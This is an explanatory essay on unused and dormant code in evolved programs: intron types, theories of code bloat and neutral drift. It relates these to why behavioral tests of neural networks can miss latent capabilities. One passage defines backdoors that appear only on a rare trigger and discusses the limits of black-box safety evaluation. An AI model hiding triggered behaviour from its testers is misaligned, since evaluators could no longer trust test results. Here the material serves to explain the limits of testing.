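# Hidden unused functionality in learned programs and the limits of behavioral testing

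## What it means for part of a program to be unused

Some programs come from an automatic procedure that repeatedly changes a program and keeps the changes that raise its score on a set of tests. The people who run the procedure may never read the result. Such programs often contain parts that have no effect on the score, so deleting or scrambling one of these parts leaves every test result unchanged.

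Researchers have studied unused parts since the 1990s in genetic programming, a field that evolves programs by a loose imitation of natural selection, and where such parts are common. In *The identification and exploitation of dormancy in genetic programming*, Jackson (2010) recorded one run in which 93% of the code in the final population never ran during scoring. Whether a program has unused parts matters more for neural networks, the learned programs behind current AI systems, because developers rely on tests to decide whether a model is fit to release. If a part had no effect on a test result, that result is poor evidence about what the part would do in other situations.

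### Evolving a program

Genetic programming begins with a population of programs, typically hundreds or thousands, assembled at random from a fixed stock of functions and inputs. The system runs each program on a list of fitness cases (inputs for which the researcher can rate the output) and combines the results into a single number, the program's fitness. It then selects parents at random, favoring those with better fitness. It makes children by crossover, which replaces a random piece of one parent with a random piece of another, or by mutation, which alters a random piece of a single parent. The children become the next generation, and the cycle repeats until a program scores well enough or time runs out.

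Banzhaf, Nordin and colleagues (1998), in *Genetic Programming*, describe R. M. Friedberg's work as an early relative of the method. In 1958 Friedberg tried to get a computer to write 64-instruction programs by changing them at random, with limited results. They credit John Koza's 1992 book with naming the field. Koza evolved trees, and most of the field followed, though other systems evolve lists of instructions or graphs. A tree here is a nested expression in which each function comes before its arguments, so (ADD X 2) means X + 2, and (MULT 3 (ADD X 2)) means 3(X + 2). Every function, input and constant is a node, and a node together with everything below it is a subtree.

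### Training a neural network

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a neural network as layers of simple processing nodes, called neurons, with connections between them whose strengths are numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and the usual method is gradient descent. At each step the training software updates every weight w by the rule

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are on some training examples, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which L rises as w rises, and η is a small step size. All the weights move at once, each in the direction that lowers the loss, and the software repeats this an enormous number of times. There is no population and no crossover, only one program that keeps shifting.

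Still, both methods put pressure on a part of a program only to the extent that it changes the score. Selection in genetic programming compares only fitness values. In gradient descent, a weight that has no effect on the loss has ∂L/∂w = 0, so the training data do not change it.

Developers train large language models in stages. In pretraining, they train a network on a vast body of text and other material, which produces a base model with broad knowledge. Fine-tuning is further training of that model on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as a large collection of radiological images, an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Like mutation, fine-tuning alters a program that already exists.

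### Behavioral tests

A behavioral test checks only the outputs a program produces for given inputs. Fitness cases and exam questions given to a chatbot are both behavioral tests. *SysAdmin* (2026), a paper on measuring power-seeking in AI models, divides evaluation methods into white-box methods and black-box methods, which assess a model by its observable outputs in response to prompts. Evaluators sometimes also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. This gives them more evidence, but the chain of thought is still part of the model's output.

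The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" to mean that results on tests before release do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world. The causes it lists include outdated tests, test questions that leak into the training data, and tasks that are too narrow. Unused parts of a program would be another cause, and better questions would not necessarily fix it, because even a good question gives no information about code it does not reach.

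### A branch that eight tests can miss

One of Jackson's examples is small enough to work through completely:

(IF (AND X1 X2) (OR D0 D1) (NOT D1))

The program's four inputs, X1, X2, D0 and D1, are each true or false. If X1 and X2 are both true, the program outputs (OR D0 D1), which is true when at least one of D0 and D1 is true. Otherwise it outputs (NOT D1). X1 and X2 are both true in only 4 of the 16 possible input combinations, so a random test has a 12 in 16 chance of missing the (OR D0 D1) branch. Eight random tests, drawn with replacement, all miss it with probability 0.75⁸, or about 10%.

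So roughly one tester in ten would finish with eight results and no information about a third of the program (three of its nine nodes). The middle branch could compute any of the 16 functions of D0 and D1, and the program would get the same score from this tester. The branch is dormant on that test set, but in actual use it decides the output a quarter of the time if all inputs are equally common.

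Tests can also reach the branch without revealing a mistake in it. Suppose the branch should use OR but uses AND. The two functions differ only when exactly one of D0 and D1 is true, so only 2 of the 16 possible inputs both reach the branch and reveal the mistake. Eight random tests miss both inputs about 34% of the time.

Random tests reach this branch fairly easily because it requires only two inputs to be true. If it required twenty, a random test would reach it about once in a million tries, and a thousand random tests would miss it entirely 99.9% of the time.

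### Several senses of "unused"

Code is unreachable if no input can make it run. Banzhaf and colleagues give the simple example of an IF whose condition is 2 = 1. A less obvious example is a program that does one thing if x is below 5, and otherwise checks whether x is below 0. The code for x below 0 can never run, because the program only reaches the second check when x is at least 5. Detecting this requires reasoning about the two conditions together, which Jackson notes is difficult in general.

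Graph-based systems have a related case, the inactive node, which has no path to any output. In systems that evolve lists of instructions, the equivalent is an instruction that writes to a memory register nothing reads afterwards. The instruction may well run, but it cannot affect the output, whatever the input. *Bridging Fitness With Search Spaces By Fitness Supremums* (2025), a theoretical study of such systems, calculates that with four registers, one of which holds the output, three quarters of the possible final instructions in a program contribute nothing.

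Dormant code does not run on any case in a given test set, though other inputs might reach it. Whether code is dormant therefore depends on both the program and the test set, and new tests can make dormant code run without any change to the program. Jackson measured dormancy by keeping a second tree of the same shape as each program and marking a node in it whenever the matching program node ran. Any node still unmarked at the end is dormant, and so is everything below it, since the arguments of a function that never runs never run either.

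Running tests takes little compute and needs no analysis of the code, but it cannot distinguish code that some untested input would reach from unreachable code unless the tests cover every possible input. Such exhaustive testing is feasible for the small logic problems common in genetic programming (one standard task has six binary inputs, hence 64 cases), but not for a language model.

Masked code runs, but its effect never reaches the output. If X and Y are equal in every test, the second factor of (MULT (ADD X Y) (SUB X Y)) is always zero, so the first has no effect. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) describes the logical version. If one input to an AND is 0 on every fitness case, the AND outputs 0 regardless of its other input, so the subtree supplying that other input has no effect, however large it is. Such constant zeros are easy to produce, for example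 by combining an input with its own negation using AND. A child that differs from its parent only inside a masked subtree must have exactly the same fitness.

Whether code is dormant or masked depends partly on how the computer runs the program. Many systems skip the second argument of an AND when the first is false. This shortcut turns a masked subtree in the second position into a dormant one without changing the program's behavior. In one of Jackson's test problems, which used only logic gates, the programs had plenty of dormant code with the shortcut and none without it.

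For neural networks, masking is usually a more useful idea than dormancy. A standard network does the arithmetic for every weight on every input, so hardly any of it is dormant in the strict sense. (Some large models route each input through only a few of their component networks, so a component could be dormant.) Masking can occur in a neuron that outputs max(0, z), a common design in which z is the weighted sum of the neuron's inputs plus a constant. If z is negative on every test, the neuron outputs 0 every time, and each weight leading out of it multiplies that 0. Those weights could have any values without changing the result of any test.

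In another, looser sense, an ability is unused if a program lacks it but could gain it through one small change. (AND D0 D1) contains no OR, but a single mutation turns it into (OR D0 D1). By contrast, (MULT 0 (ADD X X)) already contains the addition, but it outputs 0 for every X because it multiplies the sum by 0. Changing the 0 to a 1 makes it output 2X.

Both mutations change one node. In the multiplication example, the complete doubling subtree was already in the program, and the mutation only connected it. The mutation would have been no bigger if that subtree had two hundred nodes instead of three. In the AND program, the mutation supplied the new function itself. Anyone can check which of these happened in a toy program, but it is often hard to tell in a neural network, and much of the disagreement over what fine-tuning reveals is about this question.

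### Five types of intron

"Intron" is the general term in genetic programming for code that contributes nothing to a program's score. In biology, an intron is a stretch of a gene that the cell cuts out before the messenger RNA is mature, so it never becomes part of a protein.

The analogy between unused code and biological introns is loose. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) extends it to all non-coding DNA, which by the figures it cites makes up 97 to 99% of the total, and recounts how biologists dismissed this DNA as junk before finding that some of it controls when and where genes switch on. It takes that history as some support for the idea that unused code is useful in artificial evolution too. The support is weak because evolved programs need not behave like cells, and Banzhaf and colleagues warn that the two kinds of intron differ substantially. Jackson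 reports that Terence Soule and others rejected the word "intron" outright as a bad analogy, but *Bridging Fitness With Search Spaces By Fitness Supremums* still uses it, with "exon" for an instruction that does contribute.

The most detailed classification comes from *Explicitly Defined Introns and Destructive Crossover in Genetic Programming* (Nordin, Francone and Banzhaf, 1996). The paper studies the damage that crossover does to good programs, so it classifies code by what happens when something disturbs it. The table follows Jackson's restatement and uses Jackson's examples, except for (ABS X).

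| Type | Change that leaves behavior the same | On which inputs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any other code in its place | Every possible input | (ADD X X) in (MULT 0 (ADD X X)) |
| 2 | Any other code in its place | The fitness cases | (OR D0 D1) in (IF (AND X1 X2) (OR D0 D1) (NOT D1)), if X1 and X2 are never both true in the tests |
| 3 | A do-nothing instruction in place of each node | Every possible input | (PROGN2 LEFT RIGHT) in (PROGN2 FORWARD (PROGN2 LEFT RIGHT)) |
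| 4 | A do-nothing instruction in place of each node | The fitness cases | ABS in (ABS X), if X is never negative in the tests |
| 5 | Most changes, because their effect is too small to register | A matter of degree | (SUB X 2) in (DIV (SUB X 2) (EXP (EXP 20))) |

PROGN2 carries out two instructions in order. The Type 3 program moves a robot forward, turns it left and then turns it right, which leaves it facing its original direction. Removing both turns changes nothing, but replacing RIGHT with a second LEFT would leave the robot facing backwards. In Type 1, by contrast, no replacement matters. The pair of turns is an intron only if turning uses up no resources. In a well-known test problem about an artificial ant, every move, including a turn, uses up a unit of time, so the pair is not an intron there.

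ABS, the absolute value function, leaves zero and positive numbers unchanged, so a test set without negative numbers cannot distinguish (ABS X) from X. In the Type 5 example, the divisor is e raised to the power e²⁰, a number with about 210 million digits, so the computer almost always rounds the quotient to zero. Type 5 is the most similar to a neural network, where a part may add a lot to the output, a little, or an amount lost in rounding.

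The most important question for testing is whether a part of a program does nothing on all inputs or only on the ones somebody tried. Banzhaf and colleagues call a part that does nothing an intron. An intron is global if it is one for every valid input, and local if it is one only for the current fitness cases. Someone who has only the test results may be unable to tell a local intron from a global one.

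None of the five intron types is the same as dormant code. The middle branch of the IF program and the (ADD X Y) in the multiplication by (SUB X Y) are both Type 2 introns, but the first never runs in the tests and the second runs every time. Jackson introduced the term "dormant" for this reason. It refers only to whether a node ran, which a computer can observe, and not to what the node might contribute elsewhere.

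### How an unused part comes to matter

An unused part can start to matter in two ways. In activation by input, the program stays the same but receives an input that makes a dormant part run. For example, after the tester releases the IF program, somebody sets X1 and X2 to true, and the middle branch runs for the first time. An input that unmasks masked code has the same result. In activation by modification, a change to the program connects or strengthens a part that did nothing before. A very small example is changing the 0 to a 1 in (MULT 0 (ADD X X)). Jackson observes that a subtree that never runs in one program may also start running when crossover moves it into another, and gives this as one reason for choosing the word "dormant".

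Evidence that no input can activate an unused part of a program is not evidence that no mutation can, and vice versa. For example, (MULT 0 (ADD X X)) outputs 0 on every input, so a complete set of tests, if anyone could run it, would rule out activation by input, but the tester would learn nothing about what a single mutation can do.

Dormant code can also be modified over several steps. A neutral change is one that leaves the score the same. The idea comes from the biologist Motoo Kimura, who argued in the late 1960s that most evolution at the molecular level consists of changes with no effect on survival. In the IF program, a mutation from OR to AND in the dormant branch is neutral, and so are later mutations there. In neutral drift, a search accumulates such changes and can completely rewrite dormant code without changing the score.

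*Emergence of Algorithmic Languages in Genetic Systems* reports a case where drift produced something useful. The system evolved patterns of connections, and one block of its genetic code had no effect on the result. More often than not, that block still came to encode the connections the task required, and a single mutation could then bring a large improvement. *Neutrality in Evolutionary Algorithms... What do we know?*, a review of the subject, calls the findings on how neutrality affects evolutionary search contradictory, so this case shows that drift can prepare an improvement but not that it usually does.

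A backdoor is a behavior that someone plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase in the prompt. The trigger activates the behavior without any further change to the model. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) covers the wider class of models whose behavior depends on conditions that are rare in tests but common in use.

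Most results in genetic programming concern activation by modification, because the programs keep changing during the search while the fitness cases often stay fixed. If dormant subtrees often start working after crossover, that is some evidence, by analogy, about what fine-tuning might do to a neural network, but it is hardly evidence about triggers.

For AI models, the corresponding idea is a latent capability, an ability that a model does not show under given tests but shows after a change too small to have taught it. Elicitation means bringing out abilities a model already has, either with a new prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged, or by fine-tuning, which changes them. With fine-tuning, researchers also have to show that the model had the ability before the training started.

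## Theories of why evolved programs accumulate code that does nothing

Evolved programs often keep growing long after they have stopped improving. Growth in program size without a matching improvement in score is called bloat. Bloat uses so much memory and computing time that researchers usually cap program size or penalize larger programs in the fitness score.

Researchers have proposed several causes of bloat, and which one is correct affects whether we should expect it outside genetic programming. If crossover causes bloat, there is little reason to expect it in a neural network, because gradient descent has no crossover. But bloat could appear in other kinds of search if it occurs because large programs outnumber small ones.

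### Protection from crossover

Crossover usually does damage when it replaces code that matters. If a program contains a lot of useless code, more crossovers are harmless, so more of its children work as well as their parent. These children inherit the useless code, and the programs in the next generation are longer. Langdon, in *Quadratic Bloat in Genetic Programming* (2000), reports that two early papers credit this explanation to Andy Singleton. *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2025) still describes it as a prominent theory of bloat.

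Nordin and Banzhaf, in *Complexity Compression and Evolution* (1995), turned the idea into a formula. If copies of a program make up a share P of one generation, their share P′ of the next is roughly

P′ ≈ P · (f / f̄) · (1 − p_c · (C_e / C_a) · p_d)

Here f is the program's fitness, f̄ is the population's average fitness, and p_c is the probability that a program undergoes crossover. C_a is the program's total length, C_e is the length of its effective code (everything except introns), and p_d is the probability that a crossover in effective code makes the program worse. The factor f / f̄ is the effect of selection, and the last factor is the fraction of copies that survive crossover undamaged.

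Suppose p_c is 0.9, p_d is 0.8 and a program has 20 effective nodes. With no padding, C_e / C_a is 1 and the survival factor is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. With 180 nodes of padding, C_e / C_a is 0.1 and the factor is 0.928. The two programs have the same score, but the padded one leaves 3.3 times as many undamaged copies. If nothing else changed, the ratio of padded to unpadded copies would grow about 400-fold in five generations.

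The benefit soon levels off. Another 200 useless nodes would raise the factor only to 0.964, and it can never exceed 1.

A padded program can also gain by shortening its effective code, even if this lowers its fitness somewhat. Nordin and Banzhaf call fitness f times the survival factor the "effective fitness". If the padded program lost 10 of its 20 effective nodes, its survival factor would rise from 0.928 to 0.962. Even if it also lost 3% of its fitness, its effective fitness would be slightly higher than before, because 0.97 × 0.962 is 0.933. The formula therefore predicts that the useful part of a program shrinks while the whole program grows.

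Nordin and Banzhaf saw padding, or code that does nothing, build up in an experiment that evolved lists of instructions to reproduce a polynomial at ten points. They measured effective length by replacing each instruction in turn with one that does nothing and checking whether any output changed. Fitness improved quickly up to about generation 7, and then effective length fell. After that, total length grew exponentially while effective length stayed small. Crossover also did less damage from about generation 15, as the padding built up. This shows that padding protects programs from crossover, but not that protection is the only reason it grew.

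Padding that protects a program during evolution can still produce wrong outputs later. Nordin and Banzhaf give the example (IF (< X 4) (X*X) (+ 0 0)), where the fitness cases test for the squares of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The program scores perfectly on these cases but outputs 0 whenever X is 4 or more. The (+ 0 0) has no effect on these tests, and it protects the squaring code from crossover as well as any other three useless nodes would.

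One remedy is parsimony pressure, a penalty on a program's total length that loosely resembles weight decay in neural networks. In one of Nordin and Banzhaf's runs, a moderate penalty removed the introns, but the search then failed to reach an optimal solution.

### Removal bias

In a dissertation on code growth, Soule tested the protection theory on three problems from very different fields. He concluded that protection definitely causes growth but does not explain all of it.

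Soule and Foster (1998), in *Removal Bias*, propose a second cause. On average, crossover removes and inserts pieces of the same size, but removing a small piece is less likely to do harm. In a tree whose functions only return values, everything below a useless node is useless too, so useless code lies toward the ends of the branches, and a large piece probably includes something useful. The size of the inserted piece matters much less, because any code is harmless where code has no effect. The children that still work have therefore tended to lose a small piece and gain an average-sized one.

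Suppose a program is a full binary tree of 15 nodes, and one of the two seven-node subtrees below the root has no effect on the score. If crossover picks any of the 15 nodes with equal probability, it removes 3.27 nodes on average. If the other parent has the same shape, crossover also inserts 3.27 nodes on average. But crossovers inside the useless subtree remove only 2.43 nodes on average, so they make the program 0.84 nodes longer. Crossovers elsewhere make it 0.73 nodes shorter on average, but are likely to damage the program. Selection discards the damaged children, so the average size rises.

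Soule and Foster expect this effect wherever an operation replaces pieces of varying size, including mutations that swap in a new random subtree. To separate the two causes, they used two forms of non-destructive crossover, which prevents lasting damage to programs. Padding then has little protective value, so any growth that continues needs another explanation. They found evidence of both causes in at least two problems.

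### The number of long programs

Langdon and Poli argue in *Fitness Causes Bloat: Mutation* (1998) that programs would grow even if padding brought no benefit, because there are far more long programs than short ones. For example, among program trees built from six inputs and four two-argument logic functions, 6 contain no function, 144 contain one, 6,912 contain two and 414,720 contain three.

Langdon reports that above a certain size, the fraction of programs with a given score barely changes with length. Because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with length, the number with that score does too. Late in a run, the search rarely finds a program better than its current best, and selection discards worse ones. The remaining programs tie for best, and nearly all programs with that score are long.

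Langdon also used this argument to predict how fast programs grow. A typical random binary tree with N functions has a depth of about 2√(πN), or 112 levels for 1,000 functions. In earlier experiments, depth had risen by a roughly constant number of levels per generation. Since N is proportional to the square of the depth, program size should eventually grow with the square of the number of generations.

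He tested this with runs of up to 600 generations and programs of up to a million nodes. When the task was fitting a polynomial, which has continuous scores, nine of ten runs bloated. On average, program size grew as the number of generations to the power 1.9, close to the predicted 2. The tenth run got stuck on a three-node program.

On a logic problem with 64 fitness cases, the exponent reached only 1.5. The programs had become so large that crossover rarely affected their outputs, and in some generations every program had the same fitness. Langdon suggests that growth slowed because selection could not favor any program over another in those generations.

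### Evidence that separates the explanations

All these causes can operate together. The counting argument describes where a search tends to end up, and protection and removal bias are ways it could get there. *The Evolution of Size and Shape* (Langdon, Soule and colleagues, 1999) attributes bloat mainly to the exponential growth in the number of programs with length, and relates the other mechanisms to it. *An Analysis of the Causes of Code Growth in Genetic Programming* (Soule and Heckendorn, 2002) still lists protection, removal bias and "drift", its name for the counting argument, as separate hypotheses.

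Langdon and Poli compared runs with and without selection and concluded that selection causes the growth. This is hard to explain with the counting argument alone, because long programs outnumber short ones with or without selection. The likely reason is that subtree crossover does not change average program size by itself, so programs grow only if selection favors the longer children or at least removes more of the shorter ones.

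Changing how mutation works can separate protection from other causes of growth. Langdon credits Poli with observing that padding gives no protection if every node has the same fixed chance of mutating. If that chance is 1%, 20 effective nodes all escape mutation 82% of the time, with or without 180 useless nodes beside them. Any growth in such a system must have another cause. Similarly, if each inserted piece matched the removed piece in size on average, removal bias would disappear, but padding would still protect against crossover.

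Growth rates are weaker evidence because, as Langdon points out, protection and removal bias alone are not enough to predict a rate. Langdon adds that researchers reasoning from protection had wrongly predicted exponential growth. Nordin and Banzhaf did observe exponential growth, but in programs represented as lists of instructions, where crossover works differently than in trees.

A newer explanation, also for programs that are lists of instructions, is that the search passes through longer programs on its way to better ones. *Bridging Fitness With Search Spaces By Fitness Supremums* analyzes a search that only adds or removes random instructions. At a given number of edits from the best program, adding instructions is more likely than removing them to produce a better child. This could explain growth while scores are still rising. It explains less well why the trees in Langdon's runs kept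 growing when most new generations produced no better program.

### Little bloat in Cartesian genetic programming

Cartesian genetic programming evolves graphs instead of trees. A program is a numbered row of nodes, each of which applies a function to the program's inputs or to the results of earlier nodes. The researcher fixes the number of nodes in advance, so total size cannot grow. The number of active nodes, those with a path to an output, could still rise toward the limit, but it hardly does. Miller (2001), in *What Bloat?*, found very weak bloat or none on logic problems.

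Part of the reason may be that this method usually relies on mutation alone. Without crossover, programs do not need padding to protect them from it, and the search does not swap pieces of varying size. Miller proposed that neutral drift improves the search and compresses the code. Later experiments contradicted both this explanation and a rival one based on length bias, the encoding's tendency to favor certain program lengths, and left the question open.

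Even without bloat, these programs can contain many unused parts. Researchers often supply many more nodes than a solution needs because the search tends to work better that way, and the extra nodes can remain inactive.

### A pull toward simple solutions

Another counting argument seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *How the Combinatorics of Neutral Spaces Leads Genetic Programming to Discover Simple Solutions* (2024), Banzhaf, Hu and Ochoa count the programs that implement each solution. These programs form the solution's neutral space, and a search can move among them without changing what the program does. In their system, which evolves lists of instructions, this space shrank exponentially as solutions became more complex.

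A search that moves randomly among programs is far more likely to find a solution that needs few instructions, because more programs contain it. As a rough illustration, suppose every program has ten instructions, and any position the solution does not need can hold any of 50 useless instructions. A solution that needs three instructions can place them in 120 ways and leaves seven positions free, which gives 120 × 50⁷ programs. A solution that needs six can place them in 210 ways but leaves only four positions free, which gives 210 × 50⁴ programs, about 71,000 times fewer.

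*Neutrality in Evolutionary Algorithms... What do we know?* describes a similar finding by Lehre and Haddow. They used a different encoding, modeled on RNA folding, and found much neutrality for simple results and little for complex ones.

The two counting arguments are compatible because one is about the length of the whole program and the other is about the part that affects its output. When length can vary, together they predict long programs with a short working part, which is what Nordin and Banzhaf measured. When length is fixed, only the bias toward simplicity remains. Neither argument limits what the unused part would do if it ran.

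### What accepting equal scores can gain

A search that accepts children with the same score as their parent can collect useless code, and this sometimes helps. Dang, Kalkreuth and Opris (2026), in *Runtime Analysis of Cartesian Genetic Programming in Evolving Boolean Functions*, prove results about a simple search for a program that computes the AND of n inputs (true only when all n are true) using at most D two-input AND gates. The search keeps one program at a time, mutates it and tests the child on all 2ⁿ input combinations. A strict version keeps the child only if it scores better, while a non-strict version also accepts ties.

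A program that uses i of the n inputs is wrong on 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ − 1 input combinations, so each new input improves the score. Adding an input is fairly easy if the circuit has a spare connection, such as a gate that takes the same input twice. The search can redirect that connection to a missing input without losing any input the program already uses.

If there is no spare connection, the search may have to connect an inactive gate. This can take three changes: linking the gate to a missing input, linking it to the existing circuit, and routing the circuit's output through it. The strict version must make all three in a single mutation because it rejects partial steps. The non-strict version can first connect a gate that adds nothing, since the score stays the same. A later mutation can then redirect the gate's spare connection to the missing input.

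For the non-strict version, the expected number of steps to add an input is at most

1/q + 1/r + s/(rq)

where q is the chance per step of gaining a spare connection (or adding the input directly), r is the chance of using the spare connection, and s is the chance of losing it. The last term is the largest, because the search often loses a spare connection before using it. Adding up the steps for all the inputs gives a bound of O(nD⁴) evaluations, meaning at most some constant times nD⁴. For the strict version, the proved bound is O(nD⁵).

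A lower upper bound does not prove that a search is faster, and these bounds are very loose. With n = 10 and D = 20, the explicit bound for the strict version is about 5.7 billion evaluations. In Dang and colleagues' 30 runs with those settings, the strict version needed 7,539 evaluations on average.

For the smallest possible circuit, where D = n − 1, they prove that the strict version needs at least on the order of n⁶ evaluations from certain starting programs, while the non-strict bound becomes O(n⁵). Accepting ties is therefore faster from those starting programs once n is large enough. The strict version was also slower in their experiments, though extra gates helped it a great deal. For n = 9, none of its 30 runs with nine gates finished within a million steps, but all 30 runs with 18 gates did.

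The redundant gates that make the difference in the proof run and connect to the output, but they add nothing to the score. The advantage of accepting ties also depends on how the search represents programs. Earlier proofs for trees give a much better bound, O(n log n), whether or not the search accepts ties. For n = 10, the two tree-based searches averaged 59 and 83 steps even under strict selection.

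Accepting ties does not help with exclusive-or, which is true when an odd number of the inputs are true. A circuit of exclusive-or gates is either completely correct or wrong on exactly half the input combinations, so partial progress does not improve the score. The non-strict search therefore accepts every change, whether or not it brings the circuit closer to a solution. Near a solution, a change is more likely to undo a correct connection than to fix a wrong one. Dang and colleagues prove that the search almost certainly needs exponentially many evaluations, at least when D is no more than about 1% above n.

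*Neutrality in Evolutionary Algorithms... What do we know?* reviews earlier proofs by Doerr and colleagues, who also found that the effect of neutrality depends on the problem. Adding a region of constant score to the search space made the search exponentially slower on two problems. On a third problem, designed to mislead the search, it cut the time from exponential to polynomial.

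## Experiments on whether unused code later becomes active

Researchers have measured how much unused code evolved programs contain. They know much less about how often this code starts to have an effect, or whether it is useful when it does.

### How much code never runs

Jackson's main example is the artificial ant, a standard problem in which a program steers an ant around a grid along a trail of food that has gaps. The program can move the ant forward, turn it left or right, and check for food directly ahead. Its score depends on how much food the ant eats before time runs out.

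Jackson evolved populations of 500 such programs. In one run, the total number of nodes in the population grew from about 19,000 in generation 10 to 196,000 in generation 50, but the number that ran stayed close to 12,600. By the end, the average program had about 390 nodes and used 25 of them. The share of dormant nodes had risen from about 20% in the starting population to 93%.

Results were similar across 20 runs. The final dormant share was at least 75% in every run, above 90% in 13 and reached 96% in one. Jackson saw the same pattern in programs that escaped from mazes, defended against attackers in a Space Invaders game or parsed expressions. Total size kept growing, while the amount of code that ran soon leveled off.

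Some dormant ant code could not run on any trail. Take this program, which follows its first instruction if there is food ahead and its second if there is not:

(IF-FOOD-AHEAD (IF-FOOD-AHEAD MOVE LEFT) RIGHT)

The inner check comes right after the outer one, before the ant has moved, so it always finds food too and LEFT never runs. Other dormant code might run on a different trail. Jackson tested the ants on only one trail, so the 93% figure can include both code that can never run and code that might run elsewhere.

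Jackson tested each program on all 64 input combinations of a logic problem with six binary inputs, so no input could reach any code that was dormant. In one run, a third of the nodes were dormant by generation 50, or about three quarters if the computer skipped arguments that could not change the answer.

Jackson also used the dormancy records to simplify these programs. Programs in the final generation shrank by 85% on average, and one went from 2,596 nodes to 12 with no change in its outputs. The 2,584 removed nodes could not have affected the outputs on any input, though they might have if the program had been changed.

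### How crossover wakes dormant code

Crossover could wake the LEFT in the ant program above by copying the inner part of that program into another one:

(PROGN2 RIGHT (IF-FOOD-AHEAD MOVE LEFT))

The ant now turns right and then checks for food. If there is none, LEFT runs, although it could never run in the program it came from.

Crossover can also make working code dormant. In generation 50 of Jackson's ant run, 93% of crossovers replaced a dormant subtree, so the new subtree became dormant too, even if it had been useful in its old program. Jackson's system recognized these cases from its record of which nodes had run. It then gave the child its parent's score without running any tests and marked the new subtree as dormant. This cut the time for 100 runs to about a third of what it had been.

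Jackson did not count how often crossover activated dormant code, but a rough estimate is possible. If crossover chose donated pieces without regard to dormancy, about 93% of them would come from dormant code. About 7% of crossovers replaced code that ran, so roughly 6 or 7% of crossovers would put a dormant piece where it could run. Activation would then be fairly common late in a run, though the activated code was not necessarily useful.

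Jackson also tested a ban on crossover replacing dormant subtrees. The ban did not clearly hurt the search on any of six problems, as it should have if the search benefited from rewriting dormant code. The ant search succeeded 13% of the time with or without the ban, and two logic problems showed little difference. On the maze and parsing problems, performance more than doubled with the ban.

This probably happened because the search no longer spent most of its time on children that behaved exactly like their parents. The share of crossovers that improved a program rose about fivefold in the maze and parsing problems. But the ban only restricted where crossover could insert code, so crossover could still copy dormant code into a place where it ran.

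### Inactive nodes in a five-unit program

It is easier to follow unused code in Cartesian genetic programming, because anyone can find the inactive nodes by tracing connections back from the output. Collins, a critic of some claims about the method, gives a small example with seven true-or-false inputs, A to G, and five nodes, or units:

| Unit | Function | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|---|
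| 1 | eq | A | B |
| 2 | xor | 1 | C |
| 3 | eq | D | E |
| 4 | xor | 2 | F |
| 5 | eq | 3 | G |

Each unit has a function and two inputs. A letter refers to an input of the program, and a number in the last two columns refers to an earlier unit. The function eq is true when its inputs are equal, and xor is true when they differ. The program's output is the output of unit 5.

The program's output comes from unit 5, which compares G with the output of unit 3. Unit 3 compares D with E. Units 1, 2 and 4 are inactive because they have no path to the output, so testing the program on all 128 input combinations would reveal nothing about them.

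Changing the 3 in unit 5 to a 4 connects all three inactive units, because unit 4 takes its input from unit 2, which takes its input from unit 1. It also disconnects unit 3. The program then depends on A, B, C, F and G, and no longer on D or E. Its output changes on 64 of the 128 input combinations.

Neutral drift can alter the inactive units before they become active. If a mutation replaces C with D in unit 2 while that unit is inactive, no output changes. But if unit 5 later connects to unit 4, the program will depend on D instead of C.

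Such invisible changes are much more common than the change that connects the units. Nine of the program's 15 entries are in inactive units, so a mutation of a random entry alters inactive code 60% of the time. The change from 3 to 4 in unit 5 happens on average once in 150 mutations, because the mutation must pick that entry and then the right one of ten possible new values.

When unit 5 connects to unit 4 instead of unit 3, unit 3 becomes inactive code that used to work. Switching the connection back to unit 3 restores the original program, but only if no mutation has altered unit 3 in the meantime. Inactive code could therefore help a search in two ways. Old working code could return intact, or code that mutated while inactive could turn out to be useful once connected.

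### Comparing searches with and without ties

The usual search in Cartesian genetic programming keeps one parent and makes four mutated copies of it. The best copy becomes the next parent if it scores at least as well as the current one, so changes to inactive nodes can accumulate.

Accepting ties provably helps when the search starts from certain programs, and it also did better in early experiments. In *Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2000), Miller and Thomson evolved ant programs of up to 20 nodes, with 100 runs at each of 12 mutation rates. At a mutation rate of 14%, the search solved the problem in 93 runs when it accepted ties and in 39 when it accepted only improvements.

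This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the strict search works better with more mutation. It solved the problem in 52 runs at its best mutation rates, 25% and 30%. That is still far fewer than 93, and the search that accepted ties did better at every rate.

But accepting ties allows drift in inactive nodes and also lets the search move between programs that behave differently, because two ants can take different routes and eat the same amount of food. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the benefit came from inactive code.

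Experiments with spare nodes provide further evidence. Miller and Smith (2006), in *Redundancy and computational efficiency in Cartesian genetic programming*, concluded that inactive "junk" greatly helps the search. According to Turner (2015), in *Evolving Artificial Neural Networks using Cartesian Genetic Programming*, their search worked best when about 95% of the nodes were inactive. Turner objects that adding nodes cannot keep improving the search forever, since a program with unlimited nodes would then solve any task immediately.

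Much of this unused code may never do anything. *Analysis of Cartesian Genetic Programming's Evolutionary Mechanisms* (Goldman and Punch, 2015) found that large parts of a program were never active in any ancestor of the final solution. On some problems, the solution needed less than 1% of the program.

The order of the nodes is largely responsible, because a node can take input only from earlier nodes. Nodes near the start therefore have many more chances to become connected than nodes near the end. Extra nodes might help by placing more usable nodes among the active ones, even if most of the extra nodes are never used.

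### The dispute over 12-input parity

*Evolving graphs with semantic neutral drift* (Atkinson, Plump and Stepney, 2019) describes neutral drift as controversial. One dispute it mentions began when Yu and Miller claimed that neutral drift helps solve problems in which the score doesn't indicate where the solution is.

Yu and Miller tried to evolve a program that determines whether an even number of its 12 inputs are true, using only the eq function. Such a program is correct (or exactly reversed, which also counts) if it uses every input an odd number of times. All other programs get the same score. They reported a success rate of up to 55% in runs that tried at most 40,000 programs, and said that random sampling had failed.

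Collins replied that 55% was poor. Counting all formulas with up to 100 operations, Collins found that 0.003756% were solutions. If a search draws 40,000 of these formulas at random, its chance of finding at least one solution is

1 − (1 − 0.00003756)⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78

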